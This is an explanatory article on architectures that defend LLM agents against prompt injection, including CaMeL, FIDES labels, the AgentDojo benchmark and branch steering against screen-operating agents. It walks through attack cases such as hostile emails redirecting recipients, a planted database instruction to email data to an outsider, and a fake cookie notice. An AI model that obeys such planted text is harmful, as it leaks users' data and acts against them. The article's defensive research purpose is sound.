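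An employee might ask a plan-then-execute copilot to email today's schedule to her boss. The copilot plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A hostile calendar invitation can't add a recipient, but it can change everything the email says. A plan also gives little protection if its tools are broad. If the plan is to search for and move files, hostile text can make the model move confidential files to a public drive without departing from the plan.

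Map-reduce suits tasks with many similar documents. To find this month's invoices, the program has a model read each file separately and answer yes or no, then passes on the files marked yes. An attacker can get a hostile file marked as an invoice, but could do the same by sending a fake invoice. The shop could use this pattern for product reviews. If a model scores each of 200 reviews separately from 1 to 5 and code calculates the average, one hostile review can move the average by at most 0.02.

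Willison (2023) proposed the dual LLM pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The planning model can call the reading model to summarise an email, but receives only a name for the result, such as "email summary 1". It can then have the program display or send that summary without receiving the text. An attacker can therefore control the summary but can't give the planning model instructions.

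Code-then-execute replaces the list of steps with a program, which can contain loops and conditions. The copilot needs these for requests such as telling all of an employee's regular contacts that she will be on holiday, because the number of emails isn't known in advance. An attacker can still influence the data the program handles, including the text it sends.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) uses the code-then-execute pattern and closes a gap in the dual LLM design. Suppose an employee asks her copilot to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Under the dual LLM pattern, a hostile email can make the reading model return the attacker's address, and the planning model will use it without seeing it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, acknowledges this flaw in his own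 design and explains how CaMeL handles the request:

1. The planning model receives the employee's request, but none of her mail, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email.
3. The interpreter gives the email to an isolated model without tools, which has to return an email address and nothing else.
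4. The interpreter records that this address came from the email and is therefore untrusted.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy that allows mail only to trusted recipients. If it doesn't know the address, it asks the employee.

The isolated model is as easy to deceive as before. Ordinary code provides the protection by recording where each value came from, and no email can alter that record. The record also covers values that the program calculates from other values, so an attacker can't hide where an address came from by having the model reformat it.

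CaMeL may also improve privacy. Finding an address in an email is easier than writing a program, so the isolated model could be small enough for a company to run on its own computers. The provider of the planning model would then receive the employee's requests but none of her email.

### FIDES and information-flow labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a similar system that researchers at Microsoft built. Every piece of data carries two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for how secret it is. When the program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the lower trust and the higher secrecy of the two.

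The labels can also list people. If $W(x)$ is the set of people who may have influenced $x$, and $R(x)$ is the set of people who may read it, then anything made from $x$ and $y$ has the labels

$$W(xy)=W(x)\cup W(y),\qquad R(xy)=R(x)\cap R(y)$$

If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Anyone who could edit either file could have influenced the summary.

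FIDES then applies two rules to tool calls. An action with consequences may run only if trusted data led to it, and information may go only to people allowed to read it. Developers can set the first rule separately for each part of a call. For example, they can require that the recipient of a message come from trusted data but allow the message text to depend on a web page.

CaMeL writes its whole plan at the start, whereas FIDES chooses one action at a time and can use earlier results. FIDES hides a result from the planning model only if reading it would make the context less trusted. For example, the planning model might see the date of a bank transfer, which the bank's system generated, but not the payment reference, which a stranger typed.

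FIDES can also let the planner see a restricted answer about hidden text. For example, the employee might ask for a calendar entry if somebody has proposed a meeting. An isolated model then reads her mail and answers yes or no. A yes or no can't contain instructions, so a policy may allow the planner to act on it. An attacker can still force a false "yes" and choose the meeting's details, which would put an unwanted entry in her calendar.

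### A price list for a supplier

Suppose an employee with a supplier's email open tells the office copilot, "Read the supplier's email and send them the current price list." The planning model receives only this request and writes a program to carry it out. The program will read the email, find the address where the supplier wants the list sent, open the price list, have an isolated model write a covering note, and send the list with the note.

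| Data | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's email | Untrusted | The employee and the supplier |
| The address found in the email | Untrusted | The employee and the supplier |
| The price list | Trusted | All staff |
| The covering note, written from the email | Untrusted | The employee and the supplier |
| The note and the price list together | Untrusted | The employee |

The program can run every step up to the last without asking the employee, because reading and drafting affect nobody outside the company. It has to stop before sending because the recipient's address comes from untrusted text and the supplier isn't among the people allowed to read the price list. The program can then refuse to send, or show the employee the address and file name and ask her to confirm.

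Asking her also protects against her own mistakes, such as naming the wrong file. This second reason may seem pedantic, since she has just asked for the supplier to get the list. A company could apply only the rule about trust and treat her request as permission to release the file, which would save a question but remove that protection.

The company can avoid both questions in routine cases. If the plan takes the address from the company's supplier directory, which only the purchasing department can edit, the recipient is trusted. If the owner of the price list marks it as readable by staff and approved suppliers, the supplier may read both parts of the message. The copilot then sends the list without asking. The covering note is still untrusted, but the policy allows message text to be untrusted.

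### The same task with a hostile email

Now suppose the email comes from an attacker, and the company has made both changes.

| What the attacker tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| He tells the copilot to attach the client list | Nothing, because no step in the plan opens the client list |
| He gives a different address for the reply | The program uses the address in the directory |
| He claims that the price list is now in another file | Nothing, because the employee's request determined which file to open |
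| He gets a promise of a discount into the covering note | The promise goes out under the employee's name |
| He writes from the supplier's real mailbox, which he has taken over | He receives the price list |

The first three attempts fail even if the attacker deceives the isolated model completely. The promise gets through because the policy lets untrusted text into messages. The company could prevent this by using a standard covering note or having the employee read each note before it goes out. The labels don't protect against the hijacked mailbox, but an employee working without a copilot would probably have sent the list there too.

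A vaguer request gives the attacker more control over which files are sent. If the employee asks the copilot to send the supplier whatever documents its email requests, the program is allowed to choose files based on the email, and only the label on each file limits what it can send. The attacker can then collect every file marked as suitable for suppliers, but not those that only staff may read. This limit may be acceptable if the labels were chosen carefully.

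### Why a fixed list may be enough for the shop

The shop's chatbot gets the same level of protection without labels or an interpreter. Its model can only choose between showing an order, showing the returns policy, requesting a refund of a delivery charge and passing the customer to staff. Code takes the customer's identity from the session. A visitor who completely controls the model can therefore trigger only these four actions, which the shop could just as well offer as buttons on his account page.

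Customers lose some flexibility. In the strict version that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe for a furniture shop, the program compares each message with a list of requests the developers expected. It blocks anything too different, including reasonable requests that nobody thought of, which the shop can send to staff. An office copilot can't use this design for most of its work, because employees want it for tasks its developers didn't foresee.

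If the shop later lets the model write its own answers about products, the list will no longer cover everything the chatbot does. Those answers could again contain false promises, though the visitor would still have only four actions.

### AgentDojo

Much of the evidence on these designs comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built to measure usefulness and security together. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The agent gets 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or booking the cheapest top-rated hotel. Each simulated workplace also has a set of attacker goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address.

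The program plants the attacker's instructions in something the agent will read and tests every ordinary task with every goal in the same workplace. In the first version this gave

$$40\times6+21\times5+20\times7+16\times9=629$$

security tests. AgentDojo measures how many ordinary tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly during one, and how often the attacker reaches his goal. Ordinary code checks the results, for instance by looking at whether the simulated bank made a payment. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the planted text might deceive it too.

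Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They compared FIDES with a basic agent that puts every tool result straight into the context, and ran both agents with and without the two rules.

| Agent | Office tasks completed | Travel | Bank | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, without the rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Basic, with the rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
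| FIDES, without the rules | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with the rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The rules stopped the attacks on both agents. Under those rules, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic agent because hidden text didn't lower the trust of everything that followed. It completed an average of 50 percent across the four workplaces, compared with 42 percent for the basic agent. But the unprotected agent completed 84 percent, so the full protection lowered task completion by 34 percentage points. A better planner reduces the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41.

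The zeros depend partly on how the researchers counted attacks and labelled data. AgentDojo's code counted three successful injections against FIDES with the rules, but the researchers excluded them after checking by hand. Across their tests, they excluded attacks that the rules had blocked, actions that the rules allowed, and attacks that only changed the text of an answer. They also labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A company has to choose its labels without knowing where attacks will come from, and an attack through a field it wrongly trusts could succeed.

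AgentDojo's attacks use fixed wording, but that matters less here than in a test of a filter, because rewording an email doesn't change its label. If the labels and the code are right, the rules also hold against attacks that nobody has tested.

The results also show which jobs suit this approach. Only 5 percent of the office tasks required the agent to choose its actions based on what it read, compared with 44 percent of the bank tasks. For example, a user might ask the agent to follow payment instructions in a file, which the rules deliberately block. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise expect that an email assistant will rarely need untrusted text to choose its actions. That is probably true for summaries and notifications, but less so for an employee who handles whatever customers ask for.

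### CaMeL with newer models

The paper that introduced CaMeL, as Willison quotes it, claims that the design "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". In October 2026, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it with newer models in a harder setting. They divided the tools in each AgentDojo workplace among several agents, with a coordinating agent that passes on parts of each task. With more attacker's goals than the first version, this gave 949 security tests per model. (The team includes Ilia Shumailov, who also helped design CaMeL.)

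| Model | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The few remaining successes all had the same cause, which Peters-Gill and colleagues also demonstrated in a separate experiment. A user asked the system to send Julie a summary of some job applications. One record in the applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. Neither the agent that read the database nor the coordinating agent was affected, because their planning models never saw the record. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the email to the outsider to its plan.

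Each agent had followed the rules, but the text lost its "untrusted" label as it passed between them. This can also happen when the shop's chatbot passes its summary of a conversation to an employee's copilot. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, with software that keeps anything read from a tool out of the instruction channel. No attack then succeeded against any of the five models.

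CaMeL gave the strongest models very little extra protection on this test, because they resisted nearly all the attacks by themselves. It also lowered the share of tasks completed on AssetOpsBench, a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These results justify leaving CaMeL out if the test represents real attackers. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against assuming that it does on the basis of GPT-5.5's zero successful attacks, since a large public competition with attackers who adapt found successful attacks on every leading model it tested.

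Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to plan every step before it saw any data. If a search returns nothing, an ordinary agent can try another database, but CaMeL can do so only if the planner planned for that. In some cases an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and supplied data for nearby ones, and the program used the wrong figures. The planner also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, so somebody has to document every tool first.

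### Assistants that operate a screen

Planning in advance is harder for an assistant that works by looking at a screen and clicking, because the planner doesn't know where a button will be or whether a pop-up will cover it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a plan with branches for everything it can foresee, such as closing a cookie notice if there is one. A separate model looks at the screen and answers the plan's questions about it.

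These plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The assistant kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of realistic computer tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeds, so the drop in performance may be larger for a user who gets only one attempt.

An attacker can't add a step to such a plan, but he can influence which branch the assistant takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan contains a step for closing cookie notices, so the assistant clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website without departing from the plan.

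CaMeL's policies don't help much here. A policy for sending email can check the recipient, but a click at a certain point on the screen might close a notice or buy a car. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and consulting a second model, then built attacks against both checks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (October 2026) proposes deciding in advance which web requests and tool calls each branch may make, and introduces 101 tasks for testing this. Such a limit could stop the click on the advertisement from opening an unknown website, whatever the button looked like.

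### Who writes the policies

Someone has to set the policies, such as that the price list may go to approved suppliers and that only the purchasing department may edit the directory. CaMeL's developers list this work as a limitation, along with the questions users have to answer when no policy covers a case. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says any system that makes users think about security policies worries him. Overly strict policies would also bring back the approval fatigue seen with developer copilots.

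The office copilot's administrators can start with the few tools that send something out or change something, since reading needs only the usual access checks. They can take the list of readers from existing file permissions, but any mistakes in those permissions will carry over to the labels. If a salary list were accidentally shared with all staff, its label would still keep it from leaving the company.

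General rules will never fit every case. Before allowing an action, Siu and colleagues would check whether the user authorised the goal, whether the action serves it, whether the instructions came from an authenticated source, and whether the information may go where the action sends it. Labels help check the source and the destination, but they can't show whether an action, such as sending the price list again this afternoon, serves any purpose.

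Developers can make actions reversible so that fewer decisions need a policy. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (Kunkel and Doosthosseini, 2026) describes a prototype chat program whose assistant can reorganise a user's conversations only through declared changes, which the user confirms and can undo. An office copilot could similarly save emails as drafts instead of sending them, or move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them. Sending an email to a stranger can't be undone, so it still needs a policy.

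### Wrong content in permitted actions

A plan and its labels limit where information goes and which actions run, but they don't make the content correct. An employee can still pay a fraudster if a summary gives her the wrong bank account. The program can warn her that the account number came from an outside email, but she has to act on the warning.

Hiding text from the planner can also cause mistakes. In one of AgentDojo's bank tasks, the user asks the agent to change her password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the payment references because strangers could have written them. The model classified a payment as suspicious because it was large, and changed the password without reading the reference. This broke no rule, and AgentDojo counted the task as a success. In another case, the model might have changed her password because of a legitimate large payment, such as rent.

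### Side channels

An agent's choice of actions can also leak information, even if the agent sends no secret text. Suppose an employee asks the copilot to check a confidential contract and book a meeting with the supplier only if the company has accepted the supplier's offer. The invitation contains nothing from the contract, but the supplier can infer the company's decision from whether it arrives.

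FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee, but once the agent had read something secret, it would forbid nearly every action an outsider can observe, so the copilot could send almost no mail after opening a confidential file. They also exclude leaks through timing and the size of network messages.

Peters-Gill and colleagues report a related fault in CaMeL's interpreter, citing an analysis by Garby and colleagues. Suppose a plan sets a value to "not urgent" and changes it to "urgent" only if an email mentions a deadline. If the email mentions no deadline, the value stays "not urgent" and keeps its trusted label, even though it depends on what the email said. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL can leak information when it retries a failed plan, because the pattern of failures depends on data CaMeL should protect.

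These leaks are slow because each yes-or-no decision reveals at most one bit and an attacker can't add decisions to the plan. But a supplier needs only one bit to learn whether the company has accepted the offer.
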